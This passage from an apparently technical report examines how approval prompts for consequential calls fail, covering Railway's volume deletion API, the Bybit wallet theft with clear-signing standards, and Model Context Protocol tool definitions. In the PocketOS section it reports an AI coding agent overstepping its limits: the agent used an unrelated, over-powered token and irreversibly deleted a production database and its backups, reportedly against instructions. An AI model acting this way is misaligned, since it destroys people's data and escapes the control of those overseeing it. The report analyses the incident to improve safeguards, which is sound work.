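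But few of those fields would affect the approver's decision. For an ordinary refund, the approver needs the amount. On a marketplace, they also need to know whether the refund will reverse the seller's transfer and the platform's fee. The other fields can stay hidden until somebody asks for them. A reasonable test is whether some possible value of the field would make the approver refuse the call. By that test, the screen should show defaults that control money, access, deletion or duration, and can leave out most others.

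The developer who knows the server's code is in the best position to apply the test to each tool, but will sometimes get it wrong. In early 2023, Google's engineers would have had trouble marking the term field as important because they didn't know what leaving it blank would do. For a new tool, it is safer to show too many fields at first and hide the unimportant ones later.

A short prompt isn't necessarily a good one either. Flexcube's final warning was short and Raj evidently read it, but it omitted the amount. Adding "$894 million of principal" would have made it only a few words longer. Very long data is a harder problem, as the Bybit theft described below shows. A later part of the report describes a tool redesigned so that its defaults appear before approval.

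## One call that also deleted the backups: PocketOS and Railway, 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent's request had a single required argument, so it had no blank fields like those in the Citibank and Google cases. It also removed the database's backups, or at least put them out of the company's reach. An approver could not have guessed the effect on the backups from the operation's name, `volumeDelete`.

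### What the agent did

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

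To do that it needed an API token, a string that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in its API. The agent then used `curl` to send this request (Crane shortened the ID when he published it):

```text
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
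```

By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether several environments shared the volume's ID. Crane calls this a confession. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that a model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible answer whatever the real cause was. That is a good reason not to rely on the explanation, although the explanation is consistent with the request, which doesn't specify an environment.

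### Taking the call apart

The request is in GraphQL, a typed language for API requests. In GraphQL, a "mutation" is a request that changes something. Railway's schema requires `volumeId` to be text, so the call was well-formed in the same sense as a typed tool call, even though the agent sent it from a command line.

Someone reading the call can tell that it deletes a volume, but not which service uses the volume, what data it holds or whether it belongs to staging or production. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's response to the incident, confirms that it was a production volume.

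The ID may have been misleading as well as opaque. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is a volume in one environment. A volume's ID therefore doesn't identify an environment, and a single volume can apparently serve more than one. A commenter on Hacker News concluded that PocketOS's staging and production systems shared the deleted volume, though Railway hasn't confirmed that. If they did, the agent had the correct ID for the staging volume and still deleted the production data, and a colleague who checked whether the ID belonged to staging would have found that it did.

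The only warning about the backups was in Railway's documentation, but not in the entry for deleting a volume. That entry says "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." It doesn't mention backups, which have their own heading further down the page. The warning is in a list of caveats at the end of a separate page, *Backups*: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Railway's API has separate operations for wiping and deleting a volume, so even a careful reader had to infer that the rule about wiping also applied to deleting.

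Some customers already knew about the rule. About a year earlier, tlonny had asked on Railway's forum for a way around it, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and was afraid of accidentally wiping the production volume and losing its backups too. Deleting a volume and wiping it are also easy to confuse. In an older thread, *purge all data in railway postgres*, a user who only wanted to empty a database ran `volumeDelete` instead of `volumeInstanceWipe`.

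The server's reply contains no more detail than the request. After a successful deletion, Railway returns only `true`, without listing what it removed. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway had returned `true` for a volume that still existed afterwards.

### The same deletion on the dashboard

Railway's customers can also delete a volume on its dashboard, the website where they manage their systems. At the time of the incident, this was much safer than using the API, which deleted the volume immediately and permanently. For dashboard deletions, Railway asked for confirmation, scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the customer a link for restoring the volume.

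In the code Railway published for an earlier release of its command-line client, which lets users type commands to Railway, the client looks up the volume and displays "Are you sure you want to delete the volume", followed by the volume's name. The default answer is no. If the account uses two-factor codes, the client also checks one. It then sends the API the same `volumeDelete` request that the agent sent, with only the volume's ID.

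| Where the deletion starts | What the user sees beforehand | Time to undo it, before the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | A request for confirmation | 48 hours |
| Command-line client | The volume's name and a yes-or-no question | None |
| API | Nothing | None |

Another customer had already lost a database because the API and the dashboard handled deletion differently. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer asked Railway for help with a database that wouldn't start because it had two volumes attached at the same place (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer had deleted one of them with `volumeDelete`, and it turned out to hold the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard", so Railway's support staff knew about the gap before the agent made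 its call.

Showing the volume's name might not have prevented that mistake. The deleted volume was called `postgres-volume-vnwG`, and that name, like "old launch plan" above, may not have been enough to tell it from the other one. Each volume's size, or the date the database last wrote to it, would have been more useful.

Having two versions of one action can mislead experienced users in particular. Someone who has deleted volumes on the dashboard has good reason to believe that Railway keeps them for two days afterward. If an agent asks to delete a volume, that person may approve the request more readily than a newcomer would.

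### What an approver could have concluded

According to Crane, nobody had the chance to approve this call, so the incident is not evidence that an approver overlooked anything. The agent wrote its own command and used a token with far more power than its task needed. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of losses caused by AI systems, attributes the failure to two missing technical barriers, one to keep the agent from getting the token and one to prevent a single call from destroying both the data and the backups.

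It isn't clear why Cursor let the command through. Crane writes that Cursor advertises a "plan mode" in which the agent can only read until the user approves its plan. A Hacker News commenter quoted a post in which Crane said the agent was in that mode at the time. If so, Cursor's restriction failed before it would have had to show an approver anything. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented.

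But the same request could easily have reached an approver as a typed tool call. Glama's *volume_delete*, an entry in a directory of tools for agents, describes a third-party tool for deleting Railway volumes. The tool has one field, `volumeId`, described as "ID of the volume to delete". Its code, which Glama reproduces, sends Railway the same mutation. DigitalOcean's official tool for deleting a volume, listed in *Volumes Block Storage*, also takes only an ID.

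With such a tool, the approval prompt would have contained roughly this:

```json
{
  "name": "volume_delete",
  "arguments": { "volumeId": "3d2c42fb-..." }
}
```

An attentive approver who knew the task might well have refused the call, even with so little detail in it. The agent was supposed to be doing a routine job in staging, and people don't normally fix a mismatched credential by deleting a disk. The word "delete" would have been enough to prompt a question, and that could have prevented the accident.

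If the task had been to reset the staging database, however, deleting a volume would have been an expected step, and nothing in the call would have suggested that this was the wrong volume. The agent would probably have described it as the staging volume, because it apparently believed it was.

A cautious approver could have looked up the volume on the dashboard and might have seen that the production database was using it, which would have been reason enough to reject the deletion. But an approver who missed this and checked for backups would have found them listed there and felt safer, even though the deletion would remove those backups too. The tool's description encourages the same mistake by advising users to make a backup with `volume_backup` before deleting anything. If that tool makes an ordinary Railway volume backup, as its name suggests, the new backup would also have been deleted.

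To judge the call, the approver needed to know that the volume held production data, that deleting it would also delete its backups, and that the API offered no way to undo the deletion. Facts like these are short and nontechnical, and a redesigned version of the call, described below, puts them in the approval prompt.

### The dispute over confirmation

Crane blames Cursor for letting its agent ignore its safety rules, but he considers Railway's failures arguably worse. He wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. He also argues that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard, since this agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

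Abdelwahab answers that the API did what it had always done. When a program proves it has permission and requests an operation, the API carries it out, and customers' deployment scripts rely on this. He concedes that this works less well with agents, because a person who types a command knows why they are typing it, while an agent acts on its own interpretation of a task.

Many engineers on Hacker News put most of the blame on Crane, because his company had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Several were struck that his long post didn't admit any fault. One found his complaint about the missing confirmation odd. This commenter said that an API is for programs, so there is nowhere to type "DELETE", and that the check belongs in the client.

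This is partly right. A script that runs at three in the morning has nobody to answer a confirmation prompt, and another commenter remarked that an API that always waits for a person might as well have no destructive operations. But a client can show only the information it has looked up or its developers have built in. Railway's own command-line client has to fetch the volume's name from the server to include it in the prompt, and the prompt still leaves out the environment and the backups. A check in the client also protects only the people who use that client. The agent used `curl`, which sends requests without asking for confirmation.

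Other commenters described APIs that do work in two steps. One had built APIs in which the first request for a dangerous change returns only a random token and a list of what the change would affect. The caller has to send the token back to make the change. The token is valid only for that particular change, so if the affected resources change in the meantime, somebody has to approve the new list. This addresses the problem that the same call can do different things on different days.

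Several people objected that an agent would send the token back without hesitating. One wrote that the agent would just have said yes to an "Are you sure" prompt. It might have, but if it was acting on the assumption that the volume was a staging one, a list with the production database on it would have contradicted that assumption, and the agent might have stopped. Nobody can tell from this incident. The two steps are much more reliable if the client stops between them and shows the server's list to a person.

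Some Amazon cloud services have a different safeguard, called deletion protection. Once the owner turns it on for a database, nobody can delete the database until a separate request turns it off. This works well against accidents in automated scripts, but an agent with a sufficiently powerful token could also turn it off. For that reason, some commenters thought the only real remedy was to restrict permissions.

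Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited its token. Crane says that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account because the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains. If staging and production did share the volume, even a token limited to staging might have been able to delete it.

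The API's immediate deletion is the hardest design decision in the case to defend. Railway already gave people who deleted something through its dashboard two days to change their minds, and that delay is at least as necessary when a program sends the wrong ID.

### Recovery and later changes

Railway recovered the data. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him so, and Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own "disaster backups" at another location, whether or not a customer sets up backups. He also writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the dashboard, which suggests that some of them still existed. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

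When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could get the data back. Apparently, even the company that ran the server didn't know the full effect of the call.

Within days Railway changed the API so that `volumeDelete` also waits 48 hours, and it delayed the deletion of backups as well. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirmed the new two-day period. This is the same remedy as Atlassian's soft deletes. Existing scripts keep working because the request hasn't changed, but for the same reason an approver can't see the improvement in the call. In August 2026 Railway's API documentation still described the deletion as permanent, so someone who looked it up would have erred on the side of caution.

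Railway's deletion delay doesn't cover wiping. In a May 2026 forum post, *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production database's volume. The reply said that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours but a wiped one can't. Both operations remove the same data, so an approver who has heard that Railway's deletions can now be undone would have to notice the word "wipe" in a call to know that the data couldn't be recovered.

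Deleting a volume still eventually removes its backups. In a later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway tells customers that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and that they should keep copies elsewhere. A newer release of Railway's command-line client lists the date on which a volume awaiting deletion will be removed, but the confirmation prompt before deletion still shows only the volume's name.

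Railway offers a Model Context Protocol server that runs on the customer's own machine and includes a typed tool called `remove_volume`. According to Railway's documentation, the server labels destructive tools as such and returns a preview before it requires the argument `confirm: true`. An agent can fill in that argument itself, so a person sees the preview only if the client shows it to them. Railway promises a prompt only from clients that respect the labels, and it advises users to review any call to `remove_volume` before they approve it.

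## Data too long or too encoded to read: the Bybit theft of 2025 and clear signing

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The ether was in a wallet that released money only after at least three people had signed, and the signers approved the transaction that emptied it. No AI was involved. The thieves had tampered with the web page on which Bybit prepared its transactions, so the page showed the signers a different transaction from the one they signed. The transaction they signed was well-formed, but its effect was specified in encoded data that their signing devices didn't translate into readable text.

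### What the signers approved

Bybit was making a routine transfer from its "cold" wallet, used for storage, to a "warm" one used for daily business. The signers used Safe, a web application for wallets with several owners, and then confirmed the transaction on Ledger hardware wallets. These small devices hold a signing key and have their own screen, so that a signer can check the transaction even if somebody has tampered with the computer.

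Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* quotes him as saying that all the signers saw the correct address and URL on the page. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he said he didn't check the data on the Ledger device before signing. The call about the theft came thirty minutes later, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

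Two fields made the transaction harmful. One was `operation`, which was set to 1. A value of 0 tells the wallet to send a request to another contract, a program stored on the blockchain. A value of 1 tells the wallet to run the other contract's code as if it were its own, which lets that code rewrite the wallet's records.

The other field, `data`, held a second call in encoded form. This inner call went to a function named `transfer` and looked like an ordinary movement of tokens. But the thieves had written the function, and it overwrote the record of which program controls the wallet. Once their own program controlled it, they used that program to take the ether. CertiK points out that a function called "upgrade" might have raised suspicion.

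A course by the security firm Cyfrin treats Zhou's incomplete check as the decisive failure, arguing that a careful signer might have noticed an unfamiliar destination address, and perhaps the 1, if the device could display it. This seems fair, because a signer can compare an address with one written down beforehand without understanding the encoding. But telling signers to be more careful is probably not enough. Radiant Capital, a lending service, had lost about $50 million in much the same way in October 2024, and its manual reviews and simulations hadn't caught the switch.

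The number of signatures didn't help much either. As at Citibank, each reviewer relied on the same misleading screen as the others.

### Blind signing

In *Blind Signing*, Collins (2026) uses the term to mean approving a transaction whose contents you can't verify, trusting that whatever displayed it was accurate. In his harmless example, a Safe wallet deposits 1 USDC, a token worth a dollar, with the lending service Aave. The transaction has the same nested structure as Bybit's, and in the worst case a hardware wallet displays it as a string of about 1,100 letters and digits, most of them zeros.

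To read the string, a signer has to find the function's code at the start, look up its name and split the rest into arguments. They then have to work out which tokens and people the addresses stand for, and what the contract will do in its current state. Collins thinks a skilled engineer could do this at a workstation, but not a signer in a hurry with a three-line screen.

Software can easily do the first part. Ethereum contracts have an ABI, a list of their functions and argument types, which is roughly equivalent to a tool schema. A wallet that has the ABI can replace the long string with a function name and its argument values.

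Decoded data is easier to read but may be no more informative. A developer can give a function any name, so a function that withdraws money could be called `deposit`. The values are also ambiguous, since 1000000 might be one dollar's worth of USDC, a date, a length of time or a fee. Even a perfect decoding of the inner call would have shown Bybit's signers the word `transfer`.

### What typed messages add

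Ethereum already had a standard for showing people typed fields. *EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, covers messages that users sign outside a transaction, for example to authorise a trade. Wallets used to display these messages as an opaque string. Under the standard, the application sends the wallet the fields with their names and types. In the standard's example, a message has the fields `from`, `to` and `contents`, and the wallet can show that Cow is writing "Hello, Bob!" to Bob.

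The signature also covers a "domain", which can include the application's name and the contract that will check the signature. Slightly simplified, the calculation is

**signature = sign(hash(domain, types, values))**

where a hash is a short fingerprint of some data. If anybody changes a value after the user has signed, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer fits. A signature meant for one application is also useless in another that has identical fields. The standard doesn't stop somebody from submitting the same signed message twice, so each application has to prevent that itself.

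EIP-712 therefore protects well against later tampering, but it doesn't explain what the fields mean. Bloemen and colleagues mention a case where identical types have different meanings. Two common kinds of token contract both have a function `transfer(address,uint256)`, where `uint256` is a whole number. The number is an amount in one kind and identifies a unique item in the other, so a 7 could mean seven tokens or item number seven.

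A field can also have the type `bytes`, which accepts any data, including another encoded call. The wallet then shows a clear label beside a block of unreadable text. The `data` field in Safe's transactions has this type.

### A separate file that explains each field

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the missing explanations in a separate file, called a descriptor. The descriptor lists the contracts it applies to. It gives a short statement of intent for each function, such as "Send", and a label and display format for each field. Before using the file, the wallet must check that the transaction is going to one of the listed contracts. The application's developers are expected to write the descriptor, since they know how people use the contract.

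Suppose that a company lets its window cleaner collect payment from a blockchain account. (The company and the contract are invented.) The treasurer wants to allow 250 USDC a month until the end of 2026, and a colleague prepares the transaction. With only the ABI, the treasurer's wallet shows this:

```text
allowWithdrawals(0x52c9...07a1, 250000000, 1798675200, 2)
```

The main part of a descriptor for this function might look as follows, with some settings left out:

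```json
"allowWithdrawals(address payee,uint256 amount,uint256 until,uint8 period)": {
  "intent": "Allow repeated withdrawals",
  "fields": [
    { "path": "payee",  "label": "Paid to",   "format": "addressName" },
    { "path": "amount", "label": "Each time", "format": "tokenAmount" },
    { "path": "until",  "label": "Ends",      "format": "date" },
    { "path": "period", "label": "How often", "format": "enum" }
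  ]
}
```

The `enum` format means that the file lists codes and their meanings. Here 1 means "once", 2 means "every day" and 3 means "every month".

| Value in the call | What the wallet shows with the descriptor |
|---|---|
| `0x52c9...07a1` | Paid to: Bright Windows |
| `250000000` | Each time: 250 USDC |
| `1798675200` | Ends: 31 December 2026 |
| `2` | How often: every day |

The treasurer can now see the mistake, which would have let the cleaner collect about $7,500 a month instead of $250. The transaction hasn't changed, and a type check would accept either 2 or 3.

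Some of what the treasurer reads comes from outside the descriptor. The descriptor contains the label "Paid to" and an instruction to look up the name, but the wallet gets "Bright Windows" from an address book or a naming service. The wallet also has to look up the number of decimal places in USDC amounts, which is six. Collins's demonstration omits that last step, so his software translates the Aave deposit into labelled lines but still shows the amount as 1000000.

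The format is deliberately limited so that simple devices can process it. Sourcify, a project that publishes the source code of contracts, guesses in its *Introduction to ERC-7730* that the format can handle "maybe 99%" of cases.

### Who vouches for a descriptor

Clear signing, unlike blind signing, lets signers read what they approve. Ledger started the public registry of descriptors, and Bruikman (2026) announced in *Clear Signing* on 12 May that the Ethereum Foundation would look after it. Bankless' *Ethereum's Fix for Blind Signing* reported that more than 40 protocols, including Aave and Safe, had published descriptors and that Ledger's wallets already supported them. Sourcify lists working versions from the wallet makers Trezor and Ambire. The standard is still a draft.

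For comparison, Sourcify has collected more than 28 million contracts. Most presumably have no descriptor, but this understates coverage. A few popular contracts handle a large share of transactions, and one descriptor can cover many copies of the same contract.

Anyone can submit a descriptor to the registry. Ledger describes automated checks followed by a review by the registry's maintainers, but Sourcify warns that being listed doesn't make a descriptor "safe" or "approved". The working group relies instead on attestations, which are signed statements by auditors that a descriptor faithfully represents its contract. Each wallet decides which auditors to trust, and auditors can withdraw their attestations. Cyfrin published the first attestations.

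An early draft of the attestation standard, *ERC-8176*, says the standard is needed because a wallet that received a descriptor had no way to check who had reviewed it. Signed attestations also make it hard to alter a descriptor on its way to the wallet, since the altered version would no longer match what the auditor signed.

Some people object to the central registry. In *EIP-7730*, the forum discussion of the standard, one critic calls such registries "honeypots for attackers" and says that getting the file safely to the signer is the other half of the problem. *ERC-8283*, which proposes a registry that anyone can write to, warns that if wallets start to block blind signing, whoever runs the central registry could end up deciding which contracts people can use. Both objections are reasonable, but an open registry would make wallets even more dependent on good auditors.

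### When the descriptor is missing or wrong

If a wallet finds no entry for a function, ERC-7730 recommends showing something like "Unknown function" with the raw arguments. For a token it doesn't recognise, the wallet should show the raw number with a warning. The user is then back to blind signing, but knows that the wallet couldn't fully interpret the data.

Even if clear signing, then about a year old as a proposal, had already been in wide use, Bybit's signers would probably have seen a block of untranslated data in place of a routine transfer. With a descriptor for Safe, which the registry now has, their wallets could have translated the outer part of the transaction, and the label for `operation` might have revealed the trick. But the inner call went to a contract that the thieves had published three days earlier, and a trusted auditor would have been unlikely to vouch for it.

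An unreadable transaction is a good reason to stop if nearly all of a signer's transactions appear in plain words, but it looks routine if a third of them are unreadable. Clear signing also would not have helped a signer who didn't look at the device.

Alex Forshtat, who co-wrote the standard, raises a related problem in the forum discussion. If thieves take over a contract and the registry removes its descriptor, wallets will treat it like any other contract without one, and users accustomed to blind signing will sign anyway. He wants a separate status for contracts removed as malicious, so that wallets can warn people.

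Collins's firm has written a fallback called ERC-8213 for data that no descriptor covers. The wallet shows a fingerprint of the data it is about to sign, and the signer calculates the fingerprint of the intended transaction on another computer. If the two differ, somebody has switched the transaction. This check could have exposed the Bybit switch even if nobody understood the data. It doesn't help if the intended transaction was a mistake, as in the window cleaner's case, because the fingerprints would match.

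A wrong descriptor is more dangerous than a missing one. If the list of codes had defined 2 as "every month", the treasurer would have confidently approved daily withdrawals. With no definition, the treasurer might at least have asked what the 2 meant.

Such errors are easy to make. A table of examples in ERC-7730 shows 1,000,000 units of the dollar-linked token DAI as "1 DAI", which would be right if DAI had six decimal places. It has 18, so those units are worth a trillionth of a dollar. A wallet that made the same mistake would show a payment of 1 DAI as 1 trillion DAI.

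Even a correct descriptor relies on information that others supply. Castillo and colleagues warn that someone can name a worthless token "USDT", after a well-known one. A token's name could also contain the words "to vitalik.eth", making a sentence on the screen appear to name a recipient. Wallet software can also have faults. In August, Ledger (2026) fixed one that could make a device show only one item from a long list while the signature covered the whole list.

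### Two fields are enough for a payment

EU payment law has a much simpler version of clear signing, called dynamic linking. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank that handles an online payment must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

The rule requires that the payer be shown the payment details and that the approval be bound to what the payer saw. Bybit met the second requirement, since each signature was valid only for the exact data signed. This didn't stop the thieves, because they had switched the transaction before the signers approved it. Citibank's software would have failed the first requirement, because its final warning left out the amount.

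Two fields are enough here because everybody knows what a payment does. The bank moves the amount from one account to another, and the payer can't lose more than that amount. The payer hardly needs to know how the bank's software works, which defaults it uses or what else it holds.

A payment can be summarized by its amount and payee, but no fixed pair of details works for every action a general tool can take. For a deletion, the approver needs to know what will disappear and whether anyone can restore it. For a shared document, they need to know which document and who will see it. The Bybit transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet, and a screen with fields for only an amount and a payee could not have shown that. ERC-7730 can be seen as a way for each contract's developers to choose the equivalent of amount and payee for every function.

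Even for payments, the two fields are not enough when many are approved together. For a batch, the European rule ties the code to the total amount and the list of payees. Suppose a company approves $100 for Ann and $9,900 for Bob. If somebody swaps the amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so the code would apparently still be valid.

### Long arguments in agent clients

An agent's tool call can carry data that is just as hard to read. A database tool may have a single text field, `query`, which accepts a harmless search or a command that empties a table. Like Safe's `data` field, `query` has a declared type, but the schema doesn't describe the instruction inside it. A tool that sends attachments may take the file as encoded text. In Base64, a common encoding, the word "salaries" becomes `c2FsYXJpZXM=`, and a spreadsheet becomes many pages of similar text.

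Clients differ in how much they show at first. Visual Studio Code and ChatGPT's developer mode hide the arguments until the approver expands them, while Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows the command itself. Claude Code always refers commands over 10,000 characters to a person. These are the hardest commands to check, and because each one fills more than three pages with dense text, the person probably can't check them either. The person can still refuse or ask the agent to split the job into smaller steps.

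Collapsing the arguments keeps the prompt short, which is fine for a weather lookup. But it puts the approver in a position similar to Zhou's, because they see a friendly description and have to take another step to see the actual data. If the client shows everything, the approver can miss one dangerous line among 300 harmless ones. Cutting off a long value after a few lines is worse than either unless the client states how much is missing, because a reader may mistake the visible part for the whole.

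Agent users usually lack a second screen on which to check a call. At Bybit, an independent device received the real data, although it displayed the data poorly. In most agent products, the same application shows the call and sends it, so a fault in the application could affect both the display and the call, and the approver would have nothing to compare the display with.

### What a summary gains and what it drops

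For long data some kind of summary is unavoidable. A line such as "412 recipients, 9 of them outside the company" is far more useful than 412 email addresses, and ordinary code can work it out from the call. (Whether people decide better with richer prompts is a separate question, which an experiment described below tests.)

ERC-7730 lets a descriptor combine several fields into one sentence, such as "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth". The wallet fills in a template from the data to be signed and must format each value exactly as it would in a separate field. This is safer than having a language model write a summary. The model that made the call would repeat its own mistake, as with the party menu. A second model might be misled by text in the payload, much as a token's name can distort a wallet's sentence.

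Templates can still mislead. One example in the standard lets another party spend several of the user's tokens. Its template, "Approve {spender} to spend multiple tokens until {sigDeadline}", omits the amounts and seems to use the wrong date. `sigDeadline` is labelled "Signature Deadline", while a separate field is labelled "Approval expires". Somebody who reads only the sentence could think a year-long permission ends this evening.

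Lists are particularly hard to display. A developer in the *EIP-7730* discussion describes a contract that makes a batch of payments, some with the signer's money and some with money the contract already holds. Showing every amount would overstate the signer's cost, but showing only the first would be unsafe because the signer's money may be spread over several entries and currencies. The developer asks how the format could show only the entries the signer pays for.

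An agent's client would have the same difficulty displaying a list of 400 calendar changes. Showing the first three and "397 more" would be accurate, but it could hide the important one, such as a cancelled meeting at number 212. Grouping the changes by kind would be better, because the approver would read "399 moved, 1 cancelled" and could open the cancellation.

ERC-7730 sensibly lets a descriptor hide a field from the user and list its allowed values, and the wallet should raise an error if the field contains anything else. An email tool could use the same rule to hide the blind-copy field only when it is empty. If Bybit's wallets had applied the rule to `operation`, with 0 as the only allowed value, the signers would normally have had one less number to read, and they would have seen an error on 21 February.

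## What tool definitions declare: the Model Context Protocol in 2026

A descriptor file can define each field of a blockchain transaction for the person signing it. The nearest equivalent for an agent's tools is the tool definition, which the server publishes before anybody calls the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, the definition is usually the only information a client has about a tool that its own developers didn't build. Everything an approval prompt shows must come from the definition or the call, unless the client requests more information from the server.

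### What a server can state about a tool

The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to its page on tools, a tool definition can contain a title, icons and a schema for the result, in addition to the name, description, argument schema and annotations mentioned earlier.

To call a tool, the client sends the tool's name, such as `get_weather`, to the server. The title, such as "Weather Information Provider", is text for people and does not affect what the server runs. According to comments in the official Python code for the Model Context Protocol, a title may not describe the tool faithfully, so approvers are safer if they see both the name and the title.

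An approver may also need to know which server a tool belongs to. Tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search` or `delete_file`. The specification advises clients to tell such tools apart, for instance with a prefix. It also warns them not to rely on the name a server gives itself, because another server may use the same name.

The July version lets developers use any JSON Schema keyword in a tool's schema, including conditions. The schema for `share_document` could require `audience` whenever `role` is "editor". This helps with silent defaults, since the field becomes compulsory only when it matters. But a schema only sets rules for the arguments. Developers also write the whole definition before the call, so they can describe in it what deleting a volume does in general, but not what deleting a particular volume would do.

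### Handles in place of sessions

The July version also changed how servers keep data between calls. Until then, a server could store data for each session, a series of requests carrying the same session ID. A shopping server could offer `add_item` and `checkout` without mentioning a cart, because it kept one cart per session.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions from MCP, largely because clients disagreed about what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so a shopping cart stored in the session would be lost before the user could add a second item. Most desktop applications kept one session from launch until they closed, so all conversations in an application would share the same cart.

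The Model Context Protocol adopted the proposal, as its list of changes confirms. Servers that need to remember something now use identifiers like the shopping cart's `bsk_a1b2c3`, called handles:

```text
before:  checkout()
now:     checkout(basket_id = "bsk_a1b2c3")
```

Handles help the approver a little. In advice on converting older servers, the Agentic AI Foundation points out that a model can see a handle and pass it between tools, but can't see data tied to the connection. A person reading the call can likewise see the handle but not that data. A call to `checkout()` doesn't show which cart the agent is about to pay for. If the call includes a handle, the approver can notice when it differs from the one in the previous call, but still can't tell what is in the cart.

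Few servers needed to change. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, Alexander found that 90% never referred to a session ID and only 2.5% stored application data under one. Services that keep lasting records, such as GitHub and Stripe, already return an ID when they create something and use that ID in later requests.

### Why handles are opaque, and how to label them

The guidance prefers opaque handles to readable ones like Alexander's example `cart_user42_2026-03-11`, which are easier to guess. (Even `bsk_a1b2c3` is partly readable, since `bsk_` works like Stripe's prefixes and suggests a basket.)

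How much protection this gives depends on whether the server requires users to log in. If it doesn't, anybody who has the handle can use it, so the handle has to be long and random. If users do log in, the server should check their permission on every call, so that an outsider who knows the handle can't use it. Alexander compares this with the ID of a Google document, which is visible in the browser's address bar.

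Even on a server with logins, an agent that guesses a handle can reach the wrong data, because it acts with its user's permissions. After seeing `cart_user42_2026-03-11`, it might try the same string ending in 12 and reach another of that user's carts. If handles are random, a guessed one will almost certainly match nothing and produce an error. Alexander thinks current models carry identifiers forward reliably, but the model in the factory experiment invented many of its own, so random handles seem worthwhile.

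An approver, however, wants exactly what the guidance tells developers to remove. "User 42's cart from 11 March" is something a person can check.

The two needs conflict only if the same string has to serve both. The server could keep the random handle for the call and supply a separate label for people to read. The protocol already does this elsewhere. When a server sends the user a form, each option in a list can have a value, which goes back to the server, and a title, which the user sees. In the official Python types these are `const` and `title`. For an invented cart, the pair might be:

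```json
{ "const": "bsk_a1b2c3", "title": "Office party, 14 items, $212" }
```

The call would still contain only `bsk_a1b2c3`. The label wouldn't help an outsider guess the handle, and the server wouldn't accept the label in place of the handle. In the `share_document` example, the employee would have seen "Salary review, folder with 340 documents" beside the ID.

The server has to supply the label, not the model that chose the ID. The label also has to be up to date, because a cart is empty when the server creates it. The client also needs a way to identify which strings are handles. Nothing currently marks them, so a client would have to infer this from field names such as `basket_id`. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could add a marker.

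The guidance on how long handles last is less helpful to approvers. It recommends stating the limit in the description of the tool that creates the handle, for example that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity, so that the model can see it. But a person approving `create_basket` typically sees the tool's name and arguments, so they might miss the kind of default that deleted UniSuper's private cloud.

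### Four annotations and their defaults

The protocol has four true-or-false annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. If the server leaves one out, clients should assume its default value.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something; when false, it only adds | True |
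| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The second and third annotations apply only if the tool isn't read-only. A tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy data, may do further harm if repeated and may reach the outside world. The client should therefore be careful when a field is empty, whereas Citibank's payment software sent the money.

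The annotations can warn about lost data, but they are too coarse to cover disclosure within a company. Suppose the developer of `share_document` fills them in honestly. The tool changes permissions, so it isn't read-only. It adds readers without deleting anything, so `destructiveHint` is false. It works inside one company, so the developer could reasonably set `openWorldHint` to false too. A client that asks for approval only when a tool is destructive would share the salary folder without a prompt.

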